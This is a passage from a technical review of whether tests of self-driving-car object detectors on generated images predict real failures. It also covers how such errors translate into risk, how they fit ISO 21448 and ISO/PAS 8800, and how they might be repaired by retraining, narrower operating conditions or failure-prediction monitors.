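There is less evidence of this kind for object detectors. Mütze and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rosenzweig and colleagues that found a strong correlation between test results on synthetic and real data for cars and pedestrians.

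### BEV2EGO's test with pasted cars

Comparing generated scenes directly with real ones requires matching photographs labelled with the position, orientation, colour and type of each car. Boreiko and colleagues write that no such data set exists, and that they built BEV2EGO mainly for this reason. They therefore tested occlusion, the one attribute they could vary using photographs.

The test used real images of two cars seen from the side. The cars were cut out with SAM, and one was pasted over the other to hide varying amounts of it. This gave 600 frames on six backgrounds, with different types of hidden car. The comparison included only generated cars within 10 degrees of a side view, and measured how the Mean Median Score (MMS) changed with the degree of occlusion in both sets of images.

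The average rank correlation between results on real and generated images was 0.91 for the five main detectors and 0.66 for all ten models. Boreiko and his co-authors conclude from both numbers that findings on BEV2EGO's images apply well to real ones.

It is unclear what they ranked. The main text describes 0.91 as an average across occlusion rates, which suggests they ranked the detectors at each rate. The result would then be about which detector is best. The appendix describes 0.66 as an average over the detectors, which suggests they ranked the occlusion rates for each detector. That would test whether occlusion affects real and generated cars in the same way, which is the experiment's stated purpose.

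If both numbers are averages over detectors, the five added models have an average correlation of only 0.41:

(5 × 0.91 + 5 × 0.41) / 10 = 0.66

This would be a weak result, because the effect of occlusion should be easy to reproduce. When more of an object is hidden, a detector has fewer visible features to use, whether the object is real or generated. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) reports the same trend for seven pedestrian detectors at occlusion levels from 0 to 99 per cent. The trend would probably appear even in generated images of rather unrealistic cars.

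A rank correlation also ignores the size of an effect. Suppose hiding half of a car raises the MMS from 0.1 to 0.2 in the pasted frames and from 0.1 to 0.9 in the generated ones. If the score rises steadily in both, the rank correlation is 1, even though the generated images greatly exaggerate the problem.

At best, then, the test supports the claim about attributes only for occlusion. The team did not vary paint, viewing angle or background independently in the real images, so the test can't confirm that white sedans are harder to detect than grey ones. It also leaves out front and rear views, which caused many of the errors. The pasted frames also differ from ordinary photographs. The front car casts no shadow on the one behind it, and its cut edges may look unnatural.

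### Pedestrians in the dark

A better test of one attribute comes from Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, who studied how well a detector finds people in low light. They darkened real photographs instead of generating new ones, so the person, pose and surroundings stayed the same. They worked with RAW images, the unprocessed measurements from a camera's sensor. In these, the value y of a pixel depends on the number of electrons x that the light released:

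y = gx + b + ε

Here g is the gain, b is the value the camera records for black, and ε is noise from the electronics. The number of electrons also varies by chance, by about the square root of its average. A pixel that collects 100 electrons on average varies by about 10, and one that collects 4 varies by about 2. If a tester divides the brighter pixel's values by 25, the average is right, but the variation is only 0.4 instead of 2, so the picture is as dark as a real night photograph but has much less noise. The team's method reduces the light and restores the correct noise.

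To check the method, the researchers paired well-lit people with people of similar size in real dark photographs. They used the method to darken each well-lit picture to the level of its partner, then compared the detector's scores on the real and artificial dark images. They did this three times, with 500 pairs each time. The mAP and the average precision at IoU thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75 agreed within the error bars, but not with simple darkening. At a threshold of 0.80, the scores differed with both methods. This may be because the detector responds to a remaining difference between the images, or because annotators drew less accurate boxes in the real dark photographs. With only three runs, the test could also have missed small differences.

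The team then used the method to look for a failure that the real data couldn't show. On the real test images, the detector's scores were about the same at all light levels, but fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people averaged under 100 electrons per pixel. On the artificial images, its mAP fell from about 30 per cent at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10 per cent or less at 10, and below 3.5 it detected no one.

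This failure has not been confirmed in real images, because the real data contain almost no people at the light levels where it occurs. The experiment also kept the gain fixed, whereas a camera may raise it automatically in the dark. The comparison with real photographs makes the prediction more credible, but only for one detector and one attribute.

### Real obstacles and inpainted ones

Mütze and her co-authors replaced real obstacles with their strange objects, so they could test the same detectors on the 179 original photographs and the 3,539 altered ones. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 25 real objects (14 per cent) and 582 inpainted ones (16 per cent). There were so few real objects that the true miss rate for them could be anywhere from about 9 to 20 per cent, so the two results are compatible.

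The agreement was worse for most other detectors and for another prompt. The table gives the share of objects missed.

| Detector | "object", real | "object", inpainted | "object on the street", real | "object on the street", inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 14% | 16% | 9% | 26% |
| OmDet | 15% | 25% | 30% | 26% |
| MDETR | 21% | 38% | 10% | 31% |
| YOLO-World | 88% | 89% | 26% | 49% |
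| Faster R-CNN (no prompt) | 79% | 38% | – | – |

With the prompt "object", the detectors, including Faster R-CNN, rank in the same order on real and inpainted objects. But Faster R-CNN missed twice as many real objects as inpainted ones, possibly because the inpainted objects look more like the animals and household items in COCO than the real obstacles do. Faster R-CNN also returned about three times as many false alarms per altered image, and some of these extra boxes may have matched an object by luck.

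With "object on the street", OmDet goes from the worst of the four to narrowly the best. Adding "on the street" also makes Grounding DINO miss fewer real objects but more inpainted ones. The difference on the real photographs is only eight objects, so it may be due to chance.

Grounding DINO's other scores with the prompt "object" seem to contradict each other:

| Measure | Real | Inpainted |
|---|---|---|
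| Area under the precision-recall curve, at an IoU of 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Average recall over the same thresholds | 0.74 | 0.33 |

The first measure requires only a box that roughly fits. The other two also use stricter thresholds, which most boxes around inpainted objects failed to meet. Mütze and her co-authors suggest the objects' lack of realism may be the cause.

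The recorded boxes are another possible cause. The generator was given an area based on the original object's box but may not have filled it. Suppose the recorded box is 100 by 100 pixels and the new object is 80 by 80. A perfect box around the object would then have an IoU of 0.64 with the recorded box, which passes three of the ten thresholds. A detector that drew such boxes around every object and made no mistakes would have an average precision of 0.3 instead of 1. Grounding DINO's average precision on the inpainted images is also about 0.3 times its score at the 0.5 threshold, compared with 0.84 times on the real ones.

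The researchers noticed this problem with the objects from their ChatGPT list, which often came out smaller than their recorded boxes, so they lowered the IoU threshold to 0.1 for those objects. For the objects in the table, a tester could check for it by drawing new boxes around them and scoring the same detections again. Until then, the miss rate is more trustworthy for Grounding DINO, and the drop in average precision is poor evidence that it draws worse boxes around unusual objects. Even the miss rate may be slightly too high, because an object that fills less than half of its recorded box counts as a miss however well the detector finds it.

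Similar miss rates also don't mean that the detector misses objects in the same scenes. The number of misses per scene was only moderately correlated between the real and inpainted versions. Each real scene contains one object, which the detector either finds or misses, so chance would keep this correlation well below 1 even if the inpainted images perfectly predicted the risk of a miss in every scene. The result suggests that scenes that are difficult in one version tend to be difficult in the other, but it can't confirm any particular systematic error.

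### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real car

To find out whether a particular error also occurs in real images, the tester has to recreate the scene. Sorokin, Friedl and their co-authors did this for the car interiors from ISU-Test, using three people, a baby doll and real luggage, phones and drinks. Rebuilding the 53 scenes took up to six hours, or about seven minutes each. Three people who had not helped develop the method compared the photographs with the rendered images, and for each of the 53 pairs, a majority judged that both images showed the same scene.

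The team ran the BMW prototype three times on each picture and used its most frequent answer to each of 12 questions. Answers for the rendered and real scenes agreed in 89 per cent of 636 pairs and differed in about 70. This is a good result, since the system's answers were only a little over 90 per cent consistent when the team repeated identical inputs.

However, the figure is not the share of errors that recur. It also counts questions that the system answered correctly in both versions, and the team chose the scenes at random from both passed and failed tests. Suppose the system gave 50 wrong answers on the rendered images. All 50 could be right in the real car, and with another 20 answers that were wrong only in the real car, the agreement would still be 89 per cent. The more useful number would be

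recurrence rate = errors in both versions ÷ errors in the rendered version

The tester should compare the system's error rate on real scenes whose rendered versions it got wrong with its error rate on real scenes whose rendered versions it handled correctly. If both rates are 10 per cent, an error on a rendered scene does not help predict an error on the real one.

Agreement also varied by question. The system's answers about the driver's expression and gender, and about whether a phone was present, differed in only about 2 per cent of cases. It had more trouble with luggage partly hidden by the front seats and with a black seat belt on a black shirt, which is easy to overlook in the rendered images.

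The team tried to make the rendered images look more like photographs. A style-transfer network, which changes colours and sharpness but not the layout, raised the agreement by 2.6 per cent. Newer image generators made less suitable pictures because they sometimes moved the driver's arms or changed the camera's viewpoint, and those pictures no longer showed the scene the tester wanted to test.

### Photographing a predicted failure

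In this field, Metzen and colleagues came closest to such a check when they tested image classifiers on 16 real photographs of orange minivans. All 16 matched the description on which the classifiers had failed, so they don't show whether the error would disappear if the minivans were another colour. A stronger experiment would test the detector on real photographs of both the scene where it is predicted to fail and scenes that differ in one attribute, where it should succeed.

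BEV2EGO's partly hidden black sports car, which Faster R-CNN mistook for a boat, would be a suitable case, because changing its colour or hiding less of it removed the error. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Generate the scene and its neighbours again with new seeds and newly drawn cars, to make sure that the error is not a lucky find.
2. Publish the prediction before taking any photographs, including the detector's version and settings, the confidence cut-off, the number of photographs, and how far an angle or the hidden share of the car may differ from the plan.
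3. Photograph the predicted failure and its neighbours at the same place within a few minutes, so that the light and background hardly change. For the colour test, use a second car of the same model.
4. Repeat this at 16 places, with different cars of the same types, and shrink the photographs to the resolution of the generated images.
5. Run the detector and count every failure, whether it returns "boat", another wrong label or no box.

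Fixing the prediction in advance matters because a tester who has seen the results can nearly always find some angle or lake at which the detector fails. If the detector fails at 13 or more of the 16 places, its true failure rate is very probably above 50 per cent. To test the effect of colour, the tester counts only the places where the detector fails on only one of the two cars. If that car is the black one at all six such places, a split this uneven would be unlikely to arise by chance (2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3 per cent).

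If the detector also fails on photographs that differ slightly from the description, the weakness is real but broader than described. If it recognises the cars in all the photographs, the original error probably came from the generator or from a detail missing from the photographs. The tester could then paste the photographed cars into the generated street to see whether the generated cars or their surroundings caused the error.

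Confirming one error in real images would not show how many of the others are real. To estimate that, the tester has to draw errors at random from the full list, because the most striking ones may be the least typical. If 15 out of 20 also occurred in real images, the true share for the full list would probably be between 51 and 91 per cent. The sample should also include scenes that the detector handled well, since generated images can hide errors, as they did for ConvNeXt-B in the minivan test.

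Blind spots on the road would be easier to test than combinations of car type and paint. Mütze and her co-authors plan to place real objects where their maps predict misses. With a fixed camera, a tester could photograph a box at a predicted blind spot, then move it a few metres to a place where the detector should find it and photograph it again. The tester could repeat this comparison dozens of times in an afternoon.

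## What does a found error mean for the safety of a driving system, and how is it repaired?

Suppose a tester photographs a real black sports car half hidden beside a lake, and the detector again labels it a boat. The error is real, but it may not be dangerous. The standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a failure rate over seeds measures neither.

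### From a failure rate to a risk

To get from one to the other, the tester has to multiply the failure rate by three more numbers:

expected harm = encounters × miss rate × collisions per miss × harm per collision

All the numbers in this example are invented. Encounters are counted out of a billion meetings with other road users, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Subgroup | Encounters | Miss rate | Collisions per miss | Expected collisions | Harm per collision | Expected harm |
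|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple coupe in fog | 100 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| White sedan in slow traffic | 1,000,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Pedestrian on a dark main road | 20,000 | 10% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The detector misses every purple coupe, but these misses cause the least harm because purple coupes are so rare. Missed white sedans cause the most collisions, and missed pedestrians cause the most harm. A developer who started with the subgroup that has the highest miss rate would therefore repair the least urgent of the three errors first.

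Rare errors can still matter if there are many of them. If the detector had 10,000 weaknesses like the one with purple coupes, their expected harm would add up to 1,000, far more than the harm in the other two rows. Repairing them one at a time would hardly reduce the total.

Tests with generated images can measure only the miss rate. BEV2EGO generates purple cars as often as white ones, so its scenes don't show how common either is on the road. Real-world frequencies have to come from traffic counts, vehicle registrations or weather records.

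The tester should also separate missed cars from mislabelled ones before weighting them. If the detector draws a good box around a car but labels it "boat", the vehicle still registers an obstacle and may brake for it. A wrong label is more dangerous if the vehicle uses it to predict movement, for example by predicting that a "suitcase" will stay still. SCROD's error rates count both kinds of failure, and BEV2EGO's Mean Median Score treats a car confidently labelled "boat" the same as a missed car.

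### How the rest of the vehicle can make up for a miss

A driving system usually has a tracker, which links detections from successive frames and predicts where each object will be next. If the detector misses a car for a few frames, the tracker can keep the car in the system's model of the scene. Suppose the detector processes ten frames a second and has a 20 per cent chance of missing a car in each frame, independently of the others. The chance that it misses the car in five particular consecutive frames, which cover half a second, is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.

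Systematic errors are harder for a tracker to compensate for because their causes persist. The car's paint, type and surroundings are the same in the next frame, so the detector may miss it in all five frames. A tracker also cannot follow a car until the detector has found it at least once.

Other conditions change as the vehicle approaches. A car looks larger from closer up, so an error limited to cars that appear small in the image will disappear, but perhaps too late. At 72 km/h, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a vehicle needs about 43 metres to stop. At that distance, a car 1.5 metres tall is 17 pixels high in an image from a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels. If the detector finds only cars that are at least 25 pixels high, it will miss this one until it is 30 metres away, which is too close for the vehicle to stop in time.

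Other sensors can help if they don't share the camera's weakness. Radar doesn't depend on whether a car is purple or black. If the camera missed a car 20 per cent of the time and the radar 5 per cent, both would miss it 1 per cent of the time, provided their misses were independent. Sensors' misses often aren't independent. Fog, for example, affects both cameras and lidar, so in fog they could miss the same car much more often than if their misses were independent.

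The planner, which decides how the vehicle moves, can also compensate for errors by keeping its distance. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving lorries in simulation. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the lorry while noise shifted the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. At 50 metres, the typical error along the road was 2 metres. With random noise, the planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a simple standard driver model crashed in 40.1 per cent of its runs.

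The team then let a learning algorithm choose the noise at each step to cause a collision, and the lorry crashed in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. A second search method, which looks for more probable noise, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Warner and colleagues classify four of these as unavoidable, because the lorry could not have braked hard enough, and five as planner failures.

The planner therefore coped with errors that changed at random but not with certain sustained errors, such as a shift of the other vehicle to the left. A detector's systematic errors also persist from one moment to the next, so this result is relevant to them. But the experiment used wrong positions rather than missing vehicles, and a planner may react quite differently to a road that appears empty.

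### Collisions with vehicles that the system had detected

A perfect detector would not prevent every collision. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) examines DiffusionDrive, a model that plans a path from camera images, using the simulator NeuroNCAP. The simulator rebuilds real street scenes and puts a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle in the model's way, and the model's steering determines how the scene continues.

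The team counted the other vehicle as detected in a run if the model's recall was at least 0.5 at distances of 5 to 35 metres, which presumably means that the model found the vehicle in at least half of the frames. The table gives the shares of all runs.

| | Collision | No collision |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicle detected | 27.8% | 65.3% |
| Other vehicle missed | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 per cent (27.8 out of 29.0) of the runs that ended in a collision, and a second model, SparseDrive, had done so in 95.8 per cent. Seyam and colleagues conclude that planning is the bottleneck. The choice of threshold makes little difference, since DiffusionDrive's share stays between 89.3 and 97.8 per cent for values from 0.3 to 0.7.

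DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in 93.1 per cent of all runs, so most collisions would have followed a detection even if detection had no effect on the outcome. The model crashed in 30 per cent of the runs with a detection and in only 17 per cent of those without one, because most of the missed vehicles were stationary and the model avoided them anyway. In the runs with an oncoming vehicle, it crashed more often when it had missed the vehicle (79 per cent) than when it had detected it (56 per cent). Misses of oncoming vehicles were rare, so the 79 per cent may rest on few runs.

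The result shows that these two models often fail to react to a vehicle they have detected, and that a better detector alone would have prevented few of these collisions. Detector errors may still matter on the road, because NeuroNCAP tests dangerous movements and the team didn't select vehicles that are hard to detect. If the test had used only vehicles from a subgroup that the detector always misses, none of the collisions would have followed a detection.

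### Where a found error fits in safety standards

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, because the specification is incomplete or performance is limited. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software. A detector that mistakes sports cars for boats is working as built, so its error belongs under ISO 21448.

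The standard's central term for such cases is "triggering condition", which means a specific condition of a scenario that makes the system react in a way that contributes to dangerous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the system's poor recognition is the performance insufficiency.

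A subgroup such as "black sports car, half hidden, near a lake" fits this description, but ISO calls it a "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that it can cause the reaction. A subgroup known to cause errors only in generated images is therefore still a potential triggering condition. The standard also distinguishes insufficiencies that lead directly to dangerous behaviour from those that do so only together with a weakness in another part of the system. If the radar reliably finds the sports car and the planner brakes for it, the detector's error is of the second kind.

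According to *Driving safety forward*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, the standard requires developers to test known triggering conditions and to cover the operating environment well enough to discover unknown ones. Engineers can write scenarios for conditions they already suspect. *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles* demonstrates this in simulation with a hidden traffic sign. Controlled image generation is more useful for discovering conditions that few engineers would suspect, such as a lake.

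ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies to the AI parts of a vehicle and treats "output insufficiencies" and "systematic errors" as separate causes of unsafe behaviour. In ISO 21448, an output insufficiency results when a triggering condition exposes a weakness in one part of the system. A detector's failure on a subgroup is therefore probably an output insufficiency, although researchers call it a systematic error. ISO/PAS 8800 also has chapters on the safety analysis of data sets and on virtual and physical testing. ISO lists both standards as due for revision.

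On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. The proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires virtual, track and road tests, monitoring after the vehicles are on sale, and a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market.

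According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on this argument and on monitoring than on strict pass or fail criteria. A 100 per cent failure rate on one subgroup would therefore not automatically bar a vehicle from approval. The manufacturer would have to explain why the risk is acceptable or what it has done about it. Draft guidance to the rules also covers the credibility of simulations, so a manufacturer that relies on generated images will probably have to show that results on those images predict the detector's behaviour on real ones.

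### Retraining on generated images

The obvious repair is fine-tuning, or continuing the detector's training on images of the failing subgroup. SCROD and BEV2EGO can generate any number of these images, with bounding boxes. Developers usually mix them with the original training data so that the detector doesn't get worse on other images.

Seyam and colleagues provide the best evidence that a few targeted scenes can be enough for a repair, although they repaired a planner and left the detection part unchanged. They searched for movements of another vehicle that would make a particular planner crash, calculated a safe escape for each, and rendered 50 such scenes with MagicDrive-V2. Fine-tuning on these scenes reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent and SparseDrive's from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent, with the three kinds of scenario weighted equally. The gain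 is unlikely to come from adaptation to MagicDrive-V2's visual style, since NeuroNCAP makes its images differently.

Targeting mattered a good deal, since DiffusionDrive still crashed in 34.3 per cent of cases with 50 scripted scenes of stationary and oncoming vehicles, and in 30.8 per cent with the 50 scenes designed against SparseDrive. On ordinary drives, both models' collision rates stayed about the same, though SparseDrive's planned paths were slightly further from those of human drivers.

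Sarkar's experiments with simple shapes and scenes are less encouraging, because images chosen to correct known faults worked no better than random ones. But the random images came from the same balanced set as the test images, so they included many of the cases the network had missed. Targeting should help more with street scenes, because random ones would rarely contain a half-hidden black sports car by a lake.

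Sarkar also found a possible side effect in one version of the repair. This version trained the network on pairs of images that differed in only one attribute, such as the background, and penalised it for representing the two differently. The influence of the background on its errors fell from an F of 89.8 to 9.8, but that of the camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5 and that of light intensity from 10.3 to 97.6. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer. The higher F values may overstate the problem, because the repaired network made so few errors that even a tiny difference between camera angles could produce a high F. Still, a developer who checked only the background would have missed both increases.

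None of the object detector studies described here has found an error in generated images, confirmed it in real ones, retrained the detector, and shown on new real photographs that the error is gone. Adding MagicDrive's images to the training data improved a detector's average score on real photographs, but nobody had chosen those images to repair a particular error. Panev and colleagues targeted weak scene types, using real aerial photographs, but the gains they report are on generated images.

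### Collecting real images and checking the repair

Training on real photographs avoids the risk that the detector learns the generator's quirks, but photographs of rare subgroups are as hard to find for training as for testing. Staging the scene with a hired car is often more practical than searching for existing photographs of it. The developer can also use the vehicle fleet to search for matching images, or use active learning, in which a program selects the recordings most worth labelling.

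Schmidt and colleagues write that corner cases can be resolved by adding specific samples to the training data. They define corner cases only by their rarity in that data, so this is true almost by definition. The detector may still get such inputs wrong, even with the added samples. Detectors also have trouble with white sedans and city streets, which are common in training sets.

A repair therefore needs its own test, with photographs of cars and places that were not used for training. If all the new training images show one hired sports car beside one lake, the detector may learn to recognise only that car or that lake. The tester should also photograph similar scenes that the detector used to handle well, such as a real boat near the road, in case it now labels every dark shape by the water "car".

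Retraining produces a new detector, which needs to be tested again because systematic errors are specific to the detector in which they were found. The tester can reuse the generated images. The new version only has to process BEV2EGO's 10,800 images once, which takes little work compared with generating them, and comparing the two versions' results scene by scene shows where the detector has become worse. An unchanged mAP is not enough, because the detector could still perform poorly on a new subgroup. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise groups retraining with renewed validation and approval.

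### Narrowing the operating conditions

If retraining takes too long or fails, the manufacturer can stop the system from operating where the error occurs. ISO 21448 lists functional restrictions and handing control back to a person among the possible measures. This works for conditions that the vehicle can recognise or look up, such as fog, snow, darkness or a type of road, but not for errors triggered by the paint on other cars.

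Speed is a useful setting because ISO counts it as part of the operational design domain. At 36 km/h instead of 72 km/h, the vehicle in the earlier example needs 13 metres to stop instead of 43. At the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision, the car ahead is then 56 pixels high instead of 17. An error limited to small or distant cars might no longer matter at that speed.

Restricting driving in fog makes the vehicle less useful, because passengers face slower journeys or none at all. The vehicle also needs a safe way to stop or hand over control when fog arrives during a journey.

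### Monitors that predict misses

A monitor runs alongside the detector and warns when the detector has probably missed something. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built one for people missed by YOLOv8. It combines the detector's internal calculations with a description of the same image from DINO, a general vision model, and turns each into a list of 64 numbers, a and b. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

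score = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

In training, the monitor learned to give a score near 1 to images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone and a low score to the others. It rejects images that score below 0.843, a limit the team set so that the monitor would reject 5 per cent of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone.

| Share of people found by YOLOv8 | All images | Images the monitor accepted |
|---|---|---|
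| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average over six unusual kinds of image, from cartoons to bad weather | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The monitor worked well on photographs like those it was trained on and much less well on other kinds of image. The paper's results table contradicts the figure of about 85 per cent given in its conclusion for unfamiliar kinds of image too. Three methods that only look for unusual images raised the share on COCO photographs to at most 65.5 per cent, which fits the finding that detectors often fail on ordinary images.

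The percentages rose because the monitor removed images with many misses from the count, not because YOLOv8 found more people. YOLOv8 still misses people in those images, so the vehicle has to respond to each warning, for example by slowing down or relying more on its other sensors. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report what share of all images the monitor rejected, so it is hard to judge how often this would happen. At ten frames a second, a 5 per cent false alarm rate alone would mean a false alarm about every two seconds, so a vehicle could not brake hard for every warning. The monitor also has to run a second large network, and the team has not yet measured the delay.

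The test used everyday photographs rather than driving scenes, and a monitor that learns from common misses, such as small or hidden people, may not recognise rare ones. A tester could check this by using controlled generation to produce scenes where the detector fails for nearly every seed and similar scenes where it succeeds, then counting how often the monitor tells them apart.
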